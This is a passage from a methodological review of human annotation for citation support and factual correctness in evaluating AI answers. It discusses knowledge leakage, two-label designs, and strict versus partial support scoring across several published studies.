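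Sumit and colleagues' study, from November 2026, has the same limitation and a stricter rule. Ten annotators scored a system's answers to 191 questions about 14 classic novels and story collections, including *Black Beauty* and *Persuasion*. All ten knew the books. They kept the text at hand and had instructions to treat it as the only evidence. Six scored answers individually, in two groups of three that covered different books. The other four, from a university English department, agreed on a joint score for every answer. Each answer therefore got four scores between 1 and 10.

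Krippendorff's alpha for these scores was only 0.22. Most of the disagreement came from how severely the annotators marked, rather than from their memories of the books. The two most lenient members gave 7.7 on average, while the English department's panel gave 4.7. The version of alpha that Sumit and colleagues used counts such a difference as disagreement even if everyone ranks the answers alike. If one person scored three answers 8, 7 and 9 and another scored them 5, 4 and 6, alpha would be about −0.29, although both put the answers in the same order.

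Other measures in the study confirm this. The average of the four scores had a reliability of 0.77 on a statistic that ignores differences in severity. The strictest individual scorers and the panel agreed fairly well, with an alpha of 0.67. One answer about *Persuasion* explained the wrong event. The panel and one individual gave it 1.0, while the two lenient members gave it 6.25 and 7.5. The rubric gave annotators some discretion over how many points to deduct, so their scores could differ like this even if all of them remembered the novel perfectly.

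Recognition may still have affected the scores, as might the model-written reference answer that annotators could see. All the annotators knew the books, so there was no group of newcomers for comparison. If memory had raised everyone's scores by the same amount, alpha would not have been lower. The scores also measured answer quality, not citation support.

### How large is the effect?

As with outside knowledge in general, nobody appears to have measured directly how much recognition changes citation-support labels.

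The closest comparison is *KnowIT VQA* (2019), for which Garcia, Otani and colleagues collected multiple-choice questions about 20-second clips from the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory*. They gave the test questions to people who had watched at least the first nine seasons and to people who had never seen an episode. Different groups answered with neither the clip nor its subtitles, with the subtitles alone, or with both. Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25% accuracy.

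| What people saw with the question | Had watched the show | Had never watched it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.1% | 44.0% |
| Subtitles | 78.9% | 56.2% |
| Clip and subtitles | 89.6% | 74.8% |

Viewers did much better under all three conditions and mostly said they had answered from their knowledge of the show. Even with the clip, the difference was about 15 points. But Garcia and colleagues wanted questions that only viewers could answer, and 62% of them depended on something outside the clip. Nobody asked the viewers to ignore what they knew, so the results show how useful this knowledge is when people may use it. They don't provide a measured figure to replace the 40% in the two-system example.

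Garcia and colleagues marked which test questions the clip doesn't answer. Researchers could turn each of these questions and its correct answer into a claim, then ask people who have watched the show and people who haven't whether the clip supports it. The right label would nearly always be "not supported", so a higher acceptance rate among the show's viewers would suggest that they were using knowledge from outside the clip. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they watch, so both could also label clips from a show that neither group knows to check for this.

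### Changing the text or asking about it

Until someone measures the effect of recognition, projects can try to prevent it by choosing texts that annotators are unlikely to know. Obscure works are the simplest choice because their text can be left intact. But a public search assistant often cites well-known pages, and a test that leaves them out may misrepresent how well the assistant's citations work in everyday use. Recent works help only temporarily, and recent news may not help at all, because annotators may already have read about the event. New books are also under copyright, so Kim and colleagues could release their annotations but not the text needed to check them.

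Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) went further in *RepliQA*, commissioning 17,954 documents of about 1,000 words each about imaginary people, places and events. One describes a ransomware attack on the fictional Greenfield University. Writers used tools such as random name generators to avoid references to real people. Other workers then wrote five questions per document from a summary, and a third group answered them from the full document alone. About a fifth of the questions had no answer in the text.

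Each document took 60 to 90 minutes to write and annotate, excluding research. The workers shared 620 rupees (roughly $7.50) per document. The whole collection cost about 11 million rupees ($130,000), excluding the contractor's charges. Reviewers initially rejected 5% to 10% of the material. Monteiro and colleagues also released the documents in stages to keep them out of models' training data, although this matters less for people, who are unlikely to have read them.

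A less obvious drawback of invented documents is that they largely eliminate claims that are true but unsupported, which are the most vulnerable to leakage. No one can know from experience whether Greenfield University was attacked. Researchers can recreate some of these claims by citing one paragraph for a fact that appears only in another. Annotators can also still accept general claims from common knowledge, such as the claim that schools should train staff to recognise cyberattacks. Invented documents are therefore useful for measuring how often annotators misread a passage when they don't know the subject, but not for measuring how often they mislabel claims because of what they already know.

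Altering real texts takes less work than writing new ones. In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) used a language model to replace the real people, places and organisations in a set of questions and passages with fictional ones. *Beyond Math* (2024) describes three ways to rename characters in stories: with placeholders such as P0 and P1, with names from the same culture (Sheldon and Amy become Andrew and Sally), or with names from a different culture. The renaming in both papers was meant to stop language models from answering from memory, and neither paper tested whether it prevents people from recognising a story.

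Changing the names in a passage often won't stop annotators from recognising the source. A miser whom three spirits visit on Christmas Eve is recognisable under any name. Placeholders hide more than new names do, but they make a passage harder to read and remove clues that readers use, such as whether "she" could refer to a particular character. Renaming also has to be complete. The horse in *Black Beauty* is also called Black Auster, Jack and Old Crony, and an editor who missed one of these names could reveal the source or seem to introduce another horse. Somebody has to check each altered passage together with its claims, because a mismatched name would make a supported claim look unsupported.

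Altered facts are more useful for catching leakage than for preventing it. If an editor changed Dorothy's shoes to green in both the passage and the claim, an annotator who rejected the claim may have relied on memory. A few such passages can serve as control items. But if all the passages contained altered facts, annotators would have to keep accepting claims they know to be false, which belief bias makes difficult. The labels could then be too low instead of too high. The editor must also change everything that depends on the altered fact, such as a character's age after a change to their date of birth.

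The easiest measure is to ask annotators whether they recognised the source, which takes a few seconds per passage and leaves the material unchanged. The question should come after the label, because asking first would encourage people to search their memories. It should also cover exposure other than reading, such as films. Troyer's participants reported how often they had read each Harry Potter book and seen each film, and they had seen the films much more often. Asking only about books would miss a lot of what such people know. A short quiz can check annotators' answers, as Troyer's ten questions did, but someone has to write one for each work.

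Asking annotators whether they recognise a claim's source doesn't correct any labels by itself, but it lets a project compare labels for the same claim from people who did and didn't recognise it. The project can then send doubtful items to someone who doesn't know the work. That is easy for a little-known novel, but a project might struggle to find anyone who doesn't know the nativity story. The answers may also be wrong, because people can recognise a story without being able to say where they met it. They may exaggerate their familiarity if a job depends on having read the book, or deny it if they fear losing work.

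## Separate labels for factual correctness and citation support

If annotators are asked only whether a passage supports a claim, those who know the claim is true cannot record that. A two-label design gives each claim one binary label for factual correctness and another for citation support. An annotator can then mark "The Eiffel Tower was finished in 1889" as true and still reject a passage about the world's fair as evidence for it.

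Letting annotators record separately whether a claim is true may also help them keep that judgment out of the support label, because rejecting the citation no longer feels like rejecting the fact. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it. The more certain benefit is that two labels distinguish problems that a single label would combine.

### What a single label merges

Suppose an evaluator calls a claim "accurate" only if it is true and its citation supports it. Two systems each make 100 claims. The first makes 95 true claims and 60 supported ones, and the second makes 65 true claims and 90 supported ones. If 60 of each system's claims are both true and supported, both systems score 60%. But the first system needs better citations, while the second mostly needs better sources, because 30 of its claims repeat errors in the sources it cites.

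The word "hallucination" causes similar confusion. As Bao and colleagues point out, some researchers use it for false statements and others for statements that the source text doesn't support. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define both meanings formally. In simplified form, for an answer a and a reference text R:

- a is unfaithful if R fails to support at least one claim in a.
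- a is factually incorrect if at least one claim in a contradicts R, or is specific, checkable and false.

The definitions give different results when an answer adds a true detail. If the reference answer to a question about the colour of a clear sky is "Blue", the answer "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" is unfaithful but not factually incorrect. Factual incorrectness also depends on the reference, so if the reference contains a mistake, a correct answer that contradicts it still counts as a hallucination.

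Valjakka and colleagues tested how much the choice matters, using 900 answers that three small language models had given to 300 general-knowledge questions. A person labelled each answer for factual correctness. Seven model judges then labelled the same answers under different instructions. One version defined a hallucination as anything the reference didn't support, and another stated that a detail missing from the reference isn't necessarily wrong.

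When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the judge, its kappa with the human labels ranged from 0.02 to 0.31 under the stricter wording, depending on which model had written the answers, and from 0.62 to 0.78 under the other wording. In 381 of the 385 disagreements under the stricter wording, GPT-5.4 rejected an answer that the person accepted. Kappa for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less, ranging from 0.69 to 0.74 under the stricter wording and from 0.71 to 0.76 under the other.

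These disagreements count as errors only because the human labels measured factual correctness. Many of GPT-5.4's rejections may have been correct as support labels, but Valjakka and colleagues collected no human faithfulness labels to check this. They chose factual correctness because their questions came from quizzes and similar datasets with very short reference answers. They accept that faithfulness is often the right target for RAG and summarisation, so support is still worth measuring, but their results are a reason to state which property a label measures.

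### Early versions of the design

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) was an early step towards separate labels. It describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model trained to answer questions and back each answer with an exact quotation from a web page. Raters judged whether the answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply in a conversation, and whether the quotation supported it.

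GopherCite was asked to name a town in West Yorkshire on the River Aire with a rugby league team. It correctly answered "Castleford", but its quotation mentioned only the team, and the answer was rated plausible but unsupported. In a reverse case, GopherCite was asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside and replied that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside. Its quotation supported that claim, but the claim doesn't answer the question.

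Under the definition of support, raters' outside knowledge could lower a support label but not raise it. Raters had to reject a quotation if they needed more information to be convinced, and also if they "happen to know the answer is false". This keeps true but unsupported claims from being labeled as supported, but it hides cases where the model correctly quoted a mistaken source.

Menick and colleagues also measured truth in a separate task, using questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Raters saw each answer without its quotation, next to lists of correct and incorrect answers. They judged only 22.4% of the answers true, although 59.3% of the same answers had been rated both supported and plausible. At least 36.9% of the answers were supported and plausible but not judged true. One such answer stated that drinking Red Bull gives you wings and quoted the company's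 slogan. Another stated that firemen burn houses containing controversial books and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

Raters' comments suggest they knew such answers weren't true, but they still accepted them as supported, despite the instruction to reject answers they knew to be false. In these cases, their labels were closer to a text-only rule than the guidelines were. The gap is probably larger than it would be for ordinary questions, because a search about a popular myth easily turns up pages that repeat it.

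In *ExpertQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) had the same people judge both the factual correctness of each claim and its citation support. The 484 participants had formal education and at least three years' experience in one of 32 fields. They wrote questions and assessed AI answers to them sentence by sentence, first rating the support for each sentence as complete, partial, incomplete or missing. For this rating, they were told that they weren't being asked whether the claim was correct, and that they should judge from the passage alone if the system supplied one.

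Next, the experts rated factual correctness on a five-point scale from "definitely correct" to "definitely incorrect". They could use their own expertise, the cited evidence and up to two or three minutes of browsing per claim. They rated just over half of the claims definitely correct. Malaviya and colleagues suggest the experts may have hesitated because it is hard to be confident about facts in so little time. The experts spent about 14 minutes on an average answer of about six claims, or less than two and a half minutes per claim for all the ratings and for rewriting the answer.

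Even with a separate rating for truth, some outside knowledge seems to have affected the support ratings. One claim recommended baking soda or calcium carbonate to make water less acidic. The cited passage said that alkalis raise the pH and gave baking soda and sodium carbonate as examples, but didn't mention calcium carbonate. The expert still rated the support complete, while an automatic checker rejected it. Malaviya and colleagues attribute the difference to implicit world knowledge.

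The instructions allowed common-sense facts, and a chemist might count the alkalinity of calcium carbonate as one, though a pool owner might not. Every group of experts that rated support also rated truth, so the study can't show whether rating truth reduced this kind of leakage.

### What may carry over between the labels

Annotators need outside evidence to judge whether a claim is true, but they mustn't use it to judge whether the cited passage supports the claim. If they trust the source, they can count the passage as evidence that the claim is true, but knowing that the claim is true mustn't affect the support label. They should interpret the claim the same way for both labels. If an annotator takes "the band" to mean The Beatles when judging support and another group when judging truth, the labels apply to two different claims.

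If the main purpose is to evaluate citations, annotators should be asked about support before truth. Malaviya and colleagues used this order, in which annotators judge the passage before they read anything else about the claim. Facts they later find through research then can't influence the support label, though what they already knew still can. The truth label may be worse, because someone who has just found a clear statement in the passage may not look for other sources. Asking about truth first would avoid that problem, but annotators would then read the passage with the facts fresh in their minds.

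The order of questions doesn't help much when annotators finish one claim before starting the next. Someone who looks up when the Eiffel Tower was finished will probably also learn its height and who built it, and the next sentence of the answer may be about either. The *ExpertQA* experts worked through answers this way, so their research on one claim could have influenced how they rated support for a later one. Separate passes would prevent this, with annotators labeling support for every claim in the answer before they research whether any of the claims are true.

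With separate annotators, the person judging support never sees the research and feels no pressure to make the two labels match. The project can also assign specialists to the truth labels alone. But two people have to read every claim, and they may interpret it differently. Prior knowledge is also still a problem, since the person judging support may still know when the tower was finished.

None of these projects compared different question orders, separate passes or separate annotators, so the size of any benefit is unknown. An experiment could randomly assign annotators to judge either truth or support first, then measure the effect of order by comparing how often each group marks true but unsupported claims as supported.

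### Reference answers and open research

Projects also differ in what evidence they allow for the truth label. In the TruthfulQA test of GopherCite, raters compared each answer with reference answers. This method is quick and gives every rater the same evidence, but a short reference answer rarely covers everything in a model's reply. Valjakka and colleagues give the example of a model that names the capital of France as "Paris, founded in 1887", where the city matches the reference answer but the date is wrong.

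Valjakka and colleagues' annotators therefore started with the reference answer and searched Wikipedia or the web for anything it didn't settle. Two annotators agreed on 90.3% of 300 answers, with a kappa of 0.808. That is good agreement, but the researchers didn't record how often annotators searched. If annotators could judge most answers by quickly checking the reference, the result is weak evidence of how well people agree when they have to do their own research.

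Open research, as in *ExpertQA*, lets annotators check details that are missing from reference answers. But two people may find different pages, and the facts may have changed by the time someone repeats the work a year later. Open research also takes longer, so projects set time limits, which may be too short for difficult claims.

Reference answers add a risk when annotators also judge citations. If "1889" is on the screen next to the passage about the world's fair, even annotators who had never heard of the Eiffel Tower have the missing fact. A project that uses reference answers should hide them until the support labels are finished.

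### Marking additions that are true

Some datasets record truth only for statements that the source doesn't support. In *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of model-written answers with hallucinations marked, information missing from the source counts as a hallucination even if it may be true, but annotators give such information a separate mark. Researchers can ignore this mark if they want a strict measure of support, or leave the marked text out of the hallucination count if they only object to false additions.

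This takes less work than two full labels because annotators don't have to research statements that the source supports. But they miss errors that a model copies from its source. The mark is also weaker than a truth label, since it covers information that "may be truthful", not only confirmed facts.

Bao and colleagues instead combined truth and support in one scale. *FaithBench* annotators marked doubtful parts of model-written summaries as benign, questionable or unwanted. A benign hallucination clearly goes beyond the source, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and readers would find it acceptable. An unwanted one either contradicts the source or adds something that is neither supported nor factual. Annotators therefore often had to know whether an addition was true before they could choose between benign and unwanted.

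Each summary was given the worst label that any part of it received, in the order unwanted, questionable, benign. The share of summaries with hallucinations and the ranking of the models both depended on which labels counted as hallucinations. The table shows three of the ten models, with their ranks in brackets.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | All three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
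| GPT-4o | 39.3% (1st) | 52.5% (1st) | 65.6% (joint 2nd) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.3% (2nd) | 54.1% (2nd) | 62.3% (1st) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% (4th) | 62.3% (5th) | 83.6% (joint 7th) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops furthest because benign additions were the worst problem in 21.3% of its summaries. A reader who wants background information might like these summaries, while someone who needs every statement to come from the source wouldn't. (The rates are high partly because the summaries were mostly ones on which automatic detectors had disagreed.)

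Annotators agreed best on the clear cases, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.748 for the consistent and unwanted labels. Alpha was lower, at 0.679, in the two-class version, which counted benign summaries as consistent. Differences in outside knowledge could explain part of the drop, since one annotator may know that an added fact is true and choose "benign", while another doesn't know and chooses "unwanted".

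But knowledge leakage doesn't show up in the 0.679 figure. If one annotator fills in a missing fact from memory and marks the summary as consistent, while another notices that the source doesn't contain the fact and marks the summary as benign, they appear to agree because benign counts as consistent. A support label would group the benign summaries with the other unsupported ones, but Bao and colleagues don't report alpha for that grouping.

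The falling figures also have other explanations. The 0.748 leaves out the borderline labels, which should raise it. The further drop to 0.58 with a third class is unsurprising, because "questionable" is defined as a case that people may classify differently. After a pilot, Bao and colleagues removed samples that required knowledge of European sports terms, because their annotators didn't know the sports. That may have removed some of the cases where differences in knowledge mattered most.

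### One claim, two sets of evidence

Whether a claim is supported depends on the evidence provided, so the same claim can have two different support labels while its truth stays the same. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested five training methods meant to make language models more factual and found little improvement. Their main automatic score for longer answers counted the claims that web search results supported. To check this score, two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand.

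For each claim, the annotators saw up to ten web search results. For claims from biographies, they also saw up to ten passages from the person's Wikipedia article. They judged web support and Wikipedia support separately, each from its own evidence, without using their own knowledge or searching further. They could also choose "Cannot tell from evidence", which distinguishes claims the source does not address from claims it contradicts.

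The two annotators agreed on 78% of the labels for web support (a kappa of 0.50) and 82% of those for Wikipedia support (0.64). Amatya and colleagues counted "Cannot tell" as unsupported when calculating these figures. The agreement was only moderate, even though both annotators were researchers working on their own study. Annotators who are explicitly banned from using outside knowledge can evidently still disagree about a lot, such as whether a search result clearly implies every part of a claim.

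Annotators saw both sets of evidence on one screen, so those who had just read a fact in the web results had to disregard it when they turned to Wikipedia. The same problem arises when one person judges both truth and support. The audit didn't measure whether the shared screen affected the labels, but separate screens would have been safer.

The automatic scores depended heavily on the choice of evidence. In biographies by the model without the special training, web results supported an average of 35% of the claims, while Wikipedia supported only 14%. Switching sources did not change whether the claims were true, but someone who saw only the lower figure, labeled "factuality", might conclude that the model had made up most of its claims.

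Amatya and colleagues also had annotators label whether each claim was relevant, and told them to assume it was true. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model wrote that garden designers plan gardens. The claim is true and supported, so labels for truth and support would not reveal that it gives readers no information about Suarez. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the average share of supported claims in biographies by four to seven percentage points for methods that produced long answers.

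### How hard truth is to judge

Truth labels are often much less reliable than they look, even when specialists assign them. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested this with long, AI-written research reports. PhD-level specialists wrote questions about areas in which they had published, then chose the reports they felt most confident checking. A quarter of the claims they received were hidden control items.

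Huang and colleagues made most of the control items by putting an error into a real sentence from a report, for example by reversing cause and effect or leaving out an important qualification. The others were narrow claims that a language model and a person had both checked against the cited source. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

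The specialists labelled only 87 of the 143 control items correctly (60.8%). Since 120 of the items contained a deliberate error, somebody who rejected all 143 without reading them would have scored 84%. Even if the specialists wrongly rejected all 23 sound claims, they must have missed at least 33 of the errors.

The specialists did much better when they reviewed the verdicts and evidence of AI agents. Their accuracy rose to 80.4% after one round and 90.9% after three, with stronger agents in each round. In the first round, they corrected 32 of their mistakes and changed only four correct labels to wrong ones. Much of the difficulty seems to be finding the right evidence, since the specialists usually recognised it when they saw it.

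The 60.8% isn't an estimate of how often specialists are wrong in general, because the control items contained far more errors than the reports did. The sound claims could also be false, because support from a cited source doesn't prove that a claim is true. Huang and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by choosing narrow claims, such as a single statistic.

Mistakes in truth labels can badly distort the count of true but unsupported claims. Suppose 100 claims lack support, 20 of them are true, and annotators judge truth correctly 80% of the time. They will mark 16 of the true claims as true, but also 16 of the 80 false ones. The project would report 32 true but unsupported claims instead of 20, and half of the 32 would be false.

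Better truth labels take a lot of expert time. Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 hours of expert work for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim. A project without that much expert time could label support for every claim and have specialists research the truth of a random sample. The sample would give a rough estimate of how many unsupported claims are true, without letting doubtful truth labels affect the support labels.

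## How strict yes-or-no labels affect validity

Many citations back only part of a sentence. Binary labels have no option for partial support, so guidelines have to count these cases as either "supported" or "not supported". Most use a strict rule, under which the annotator labels the whole claim "not supported" unless the cited passage backs every part of it.

A strict yes-or-no rule gives partly supported and unsupported sentences the same label, "not supported", as two examples from Upadhyay and colleagues show. The cited page is about sport and mentions Jackie Robinson's entry into baseball. One sentence states that events such as Robinson's breaking of racial barriers still resonate and that racial inequality remains a concern, and it has partial support. The other is about COVID-19 disrupting training and sponsorship, which the page doesn't mention, so it has no support.

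### For and against the strict rule

The strict rule gives annotators fewer decisions. With three levels, they also have to decide whether a source gives partial support or none. For example, it isn't obvious whether a page that only names Robinson backs any part of the sentence about him. The strict label is also clear to readers, who can check every part of a supported sentence against its source.

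Partial support is harder to interpret, because a passage that backs nine details out of ten gets the same half credit as a passage that backs one. Half credit is also too generous when the missing part is the one that matters, as when a sentence says that a drug relieves headaches and is safe during pregnancy, but the passage covers only headaches.

But a developer who sees only strict labels can't tell whether a citation supports most of a sentence or is irrelevant to it. Cutting a clause might fix the sentence about Robinson, while the one about COVID-19 needs a different source.

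Strict scores also depend on how a system divides its facts into sentences. Suppose a passage gives the year of George Harrison's birth and the year of his first solo album, but not his birthplace. One system writes that Harrison, who was born in Liverpool in 1943, released the album in 1968, and it gets no credit. Another system states the same three facts in three sentences and scores 67%, although readers can check the same two facts in both answers.

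### Splitting claims into parts

The same dependence appears in real labels. *WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared Wikipedia sentences with the web pages they cite. A language model split each sentence into subclaims, three on average, and crowdworkers labelled every subclaim and found 55.8% of them supported. When a sentence counted as supported only if all its subclaims were, the same judgments made 33.0% of sentences supported. Another 54.7% of sentences were partially supported, so more than four-fifths of those that the strict rule would reject had some support.

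These percentages don't describe Wikipedia as a whole. Kamoi and colleagues wanted difficult cases, so they kept only 16.3% of the original sentences. They removed sentences that didn't split into two to six parts and those that an automatic checker found fully supported.

Strict scores tend to fall as sentences get longer. If each part independently had a 90% chance of being supported, a sentence with three parts would pass 73% of the time and one with five parts 59%. In practice, the parts of a sentence tend to be supported or unsupported together. With the 55.8% rate from *WiCE*, a sentence with three independent parts would pass only about 17% of the time, roughly half the actual pass rate.

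Splitting a claim into parts can expose errors that a judgment of the whole sentence misses. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), the evidence supports two parts of a claim about a gene variant and contradicts the third. An automatic checker accepted the whole claim but rejected the third part when it checked the parts separately. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also found that a model tended to accept claims with several parts on partial evidence when it judged each claim as a whole.

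If a claim is split into pieces that are too small, the pieces lose their context. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) discusses the claim that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments. If only the year is wrong, a strict label on the whole claim rejects the population figure too. But someone who sees only "France has a population of 64.5 million" doesn't know which year or territory to check.

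This method keeps the core statement and its qualifications together but scores each one separately, so a claim with three units gets two-thirds credit if only the year is wrong. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, its scores differed from human scores by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 9.0 for a method that scored each claim as a whole. The improvement is small, and the comparison favours methods that divide claims finely, because the human scores were also calculated as shares of small facts. Two-thirds credit can also be too generous, since a population figure with the wrong year may be useless to a reader.

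### Three levels at TREC

The 2024 TREC track used three levels of support, so its data show how much the treatment of partial support matters. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 45 systems. NIST's annotators compared each answer sentence with the first passage it cited. They labelled 6,742 sentences from scratch, 2,752 as fully supported, 1,652 as partially supported and 2,338 as unsupported. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o labelled the same sentences.

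| How partial support counts | Support according to annotators | Support according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| As no support | 41% | 46% |
| As half | 53% | 64% |
| As support | 65% | 82% |

The annotators' support rate rises by 24 percentage points from the strictest rule to the most lenient. The gap between the annotators and GPT-4o also grows, from 5 points to 17, so GPT-4o looks like a much closer substitute for the annotators under strict scoring than under lenient scoring.

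The annotators and GPT-4o chose the same level of support (full, partial or none) for 56% of the sentences. Merging "partial" and "none" raises agreement to about 74% and kappa, calculated from the published figures, from about 0.33 to 0.47. The increase comes from no longer counting disagreements between those two levels, which affected 18% of all sentences, and not from better judgments. For another 19%, the disagreement was between "full" and "partial", a distinction the strict rule still requires annotators to make.

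For another 4,165 sentences, annotators saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement was 72%. These sentences came from different topics, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. But we would expect the increase if people tend to accept a suggested label unless it is plainly wrong, so the 72% is weak evidence that GPT-4o was right.

Thakur and colleagues then had another person judge 537 of the disagreements without seeing either label. The judge matched GPT-4o about half the time and the original annotators about a third of the time. For sentences that the original annotators had labelled from scratch, the judge's kappa was 0.29 with GPT-4o and −0.03 with the annotators. For sentences where the annotators had seen GPT-4o's label, the kappas were 0.27 and 0.07.

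This suggests that many of the disagreements were annotators' mistakes, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o was more accurate overall. The sample contained only disagreements, so anyone who sided with GPT-4o had to contradict the first annotator. The new judge also had a different threshold from both, choosing full support for 50% of the sentences, while GPT-4o chose partial support for about half and the first annotators chose no support for 47%. One additional judge can't establish which threshold was right.

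Some labels were clearly wrong. Annotators missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage and chose "no support". They also made the opposite mistake. One annotator chose full support for an answer stating that Taylor Swift began dating Harry Styles soon after breaking up with Conor Kennedy, although the passage didn't support the claim. A binary scale wouldn't have prevented this error. Thakur and colleagues suspect that annotators sometimes relied on memory in such cases.

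### RAGTIME's stricter score

In 2025, TREC's RAG track continued to give partial support half credit, while a new track called RAGTIME gave it none. RAGTIME's systems wrote reports based on news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026) explain in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* that annotators still chose between full, partial and no support, but only full support counted in the score because a partial label doesn't record which information lacks support.

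RAGTIME also required every document cited for a sentence to support the whole sentence by itself. Suppose a system states that Harrison was 25 when his album came out, and cites one page for his date of birth and another for the release date. The two pages together establish his age, and the "according to" test allows annotators to combine passages. RAGTIME would count the sentence as unsupported because neither page is enough alone. A well-supported sentence would also fail if the system added a weak citation to it.

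The RAG track's example answer has one fully supported sentence, one partly supported sentence and one uncited sentence. It scores 0.5 under the track's own rule, but would score 0.33 under RAGTIME's rule if the uncited sentence also counted as unsupported.

Requiring every citation to pass also magnifies annotators' mistakes. If annotators wrongly reject 10% of good citations, independently each time, a sentence with three good citations has a 73% chance of passing.

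People labelled only 17,071 of RAGTIME's 25,032 pairs of sentences and documents because of an error in assigning the work, and GPT-5 Mini labelled the rest. On a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs that people had labelled, the model's precision and recall were both about 81%. Lawrie and colleagues found similar agreement when they checked a small sample of the annotators' work. With that much disagreement, small differences between strict scores may mean little.

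### When annotators accept mostly correct texts

Annotators can fail to apply a strict rule even when the guidelines state it. Someone who reads five accurate sentences and one inaccurate one may feel that the text is sound and accept it. Zhang, Feng and Zhou tested this in *Averaging Bias* (August 2026), using four collections of texts that each had a single overall label.

Five language models judged every sentence separately, giving 1 if the source supported it and 0 if not. Zhang, Feng and Zhou then combined these judgments by taking the minimum and, separately, the mean. The minimum follows the strict rule, because a single 0 makes the result 0. The mean is the share of supported sentences. A summary with two supported sentences and one unsupported sentence therefore has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67.

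The researchers measured how closely each result correlated with the overall labels. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no linear relationship. If the labels followed the strict rule and the models made no mistakes, the minimum would match them perfectly. A mean that fits the labels at least as well as the minimum does suggests that the labels aren't strict.

The models' mistakes complicate the comparison because a single false alarm reduces the minimum to 0 but lowers the mean only slightly. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the test would remain valid if the models misjudged fewer than 17.5% of sentences in AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% in AggreFact-Other. The other two collections had no limit below 50%. The researchers estimated the error rates by labelling sentences from 100 texts themselves, and all the rates fell below these limits.

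The table gives the correlations for Qwen3-32B, the largest of the five models. The last two columns cover texts labelled faithful in which all five models rejected at least one sentence, and the researchers' verdicts on a sample of those sentences.

| Collection | Minimum | Mean | Models for which the mean fits better | Faithful texts with a sentence that all five rejected | Sentences confirmed as unsupported |
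|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The two collections with consistent results are the hardest to interpret. HaluEval's "faithful" summaries are the reference summaries that came with news articles. HaluEval assumed they were accurate, and no annotator judged them. The 24 confirmed errors show that this assumption was often wrong, but they don't show how annotators apply a rule.

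The software that split AggreFact-Other's texts into sentences often produced fragments, and the researchers couldn't use 54% of the pieces they sampled. For two of the five models, the labels fit the mean less closely than they fit a rule that passes any text with at least one supported sentence. Annotators probably didn't follow such a rule, so the fragments may explain part of the result.

In AggreFact-CNN, the estimated error rates are below the limit, but the 95% confidence intervals for all five models extend above it. Some of its labels also began as ratings rather than strict yes-or-no answers. For one group of summaries, annotators scored consistency from 1 to 5, and researchers later counted a summary as consistent only if every annotator gave it a 5.

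The manual review is more convincing because it found specific mistakes. One summary said that Barcelona were six points clear, while the article said that their manager was six games from winning the title. But some of the confirmed errors were leftover web text, such as an invitation to click for a full column, which annotators could reasonably have ignored. The researchers also did the review themselves and labeled only sentences that all five models had rejected, with no accepted sentences for comparison.

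A further experiment is closer to citation labelling because annotators had labelled individual summary sentences, taken from TofuEval and MSumBench. A model split each sentence into about five subclaims. For all five models in both datasets, the mean of the subclaim scores fit the labels better than the minimum. All five models rejected at least one subclaim in 13.9% of the accepted TofuEval sentences and 9.8% of the accepted MSumBench sentences. The researchers reviewed ten such sentences from each dataset and confirmed errors in four from TofuEval and five from MSumBench. If those proportions held, at least one accepted sentence in twenty would contain an unsupported part, though 20 cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

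Several of the confirmed errors were small and easy to miss. One sentence had the wrong resolution number, 20-0386 instead of 21-0386. Another said a resolution passed unanimously, where the source had only "the ayes have it". But one accepted sentence was mostly unsupported, naming a laboratory technique and three organs that are not in the source.

These labels may come from carelessness rather than a lenient standard. Suppose an annotator applies the strict rule but overlooks each unsupported part 30% of the time. A text with one such part passes 30% of the time, a text with two passes 9% and a text with three about 3%. Texts with more unsupported parts pass less often, much as they would if the annotator were judging overall quality, so Zhang and colleagues' test can't distinguish the two explanations. Annotators may also fill in the missing evidence from memory. In all three cases, the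 label is "supported" although the strict rule requires "not supported".

### Claims stronger than their evidence

A passage can mention every part of a claim without supporting it if the claim is worded too strongly. *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, published in May 2026, examines five ways this happens.

| What changes | What the passage supports | Overstated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Taking sodium valproate during pregnancy is associated with a risk of disorders in the child | Taking it results in that risk |
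| Certainty | Men may have been more susceptible to the plague of 1361–1362 | Men were more susceptible |
| Scope | A trial compared two drugs in children with prolonged seizures | The result applies to patients of any age |
| Time | New Jersey had nine casinos in 2019 | It has nine casinos now |
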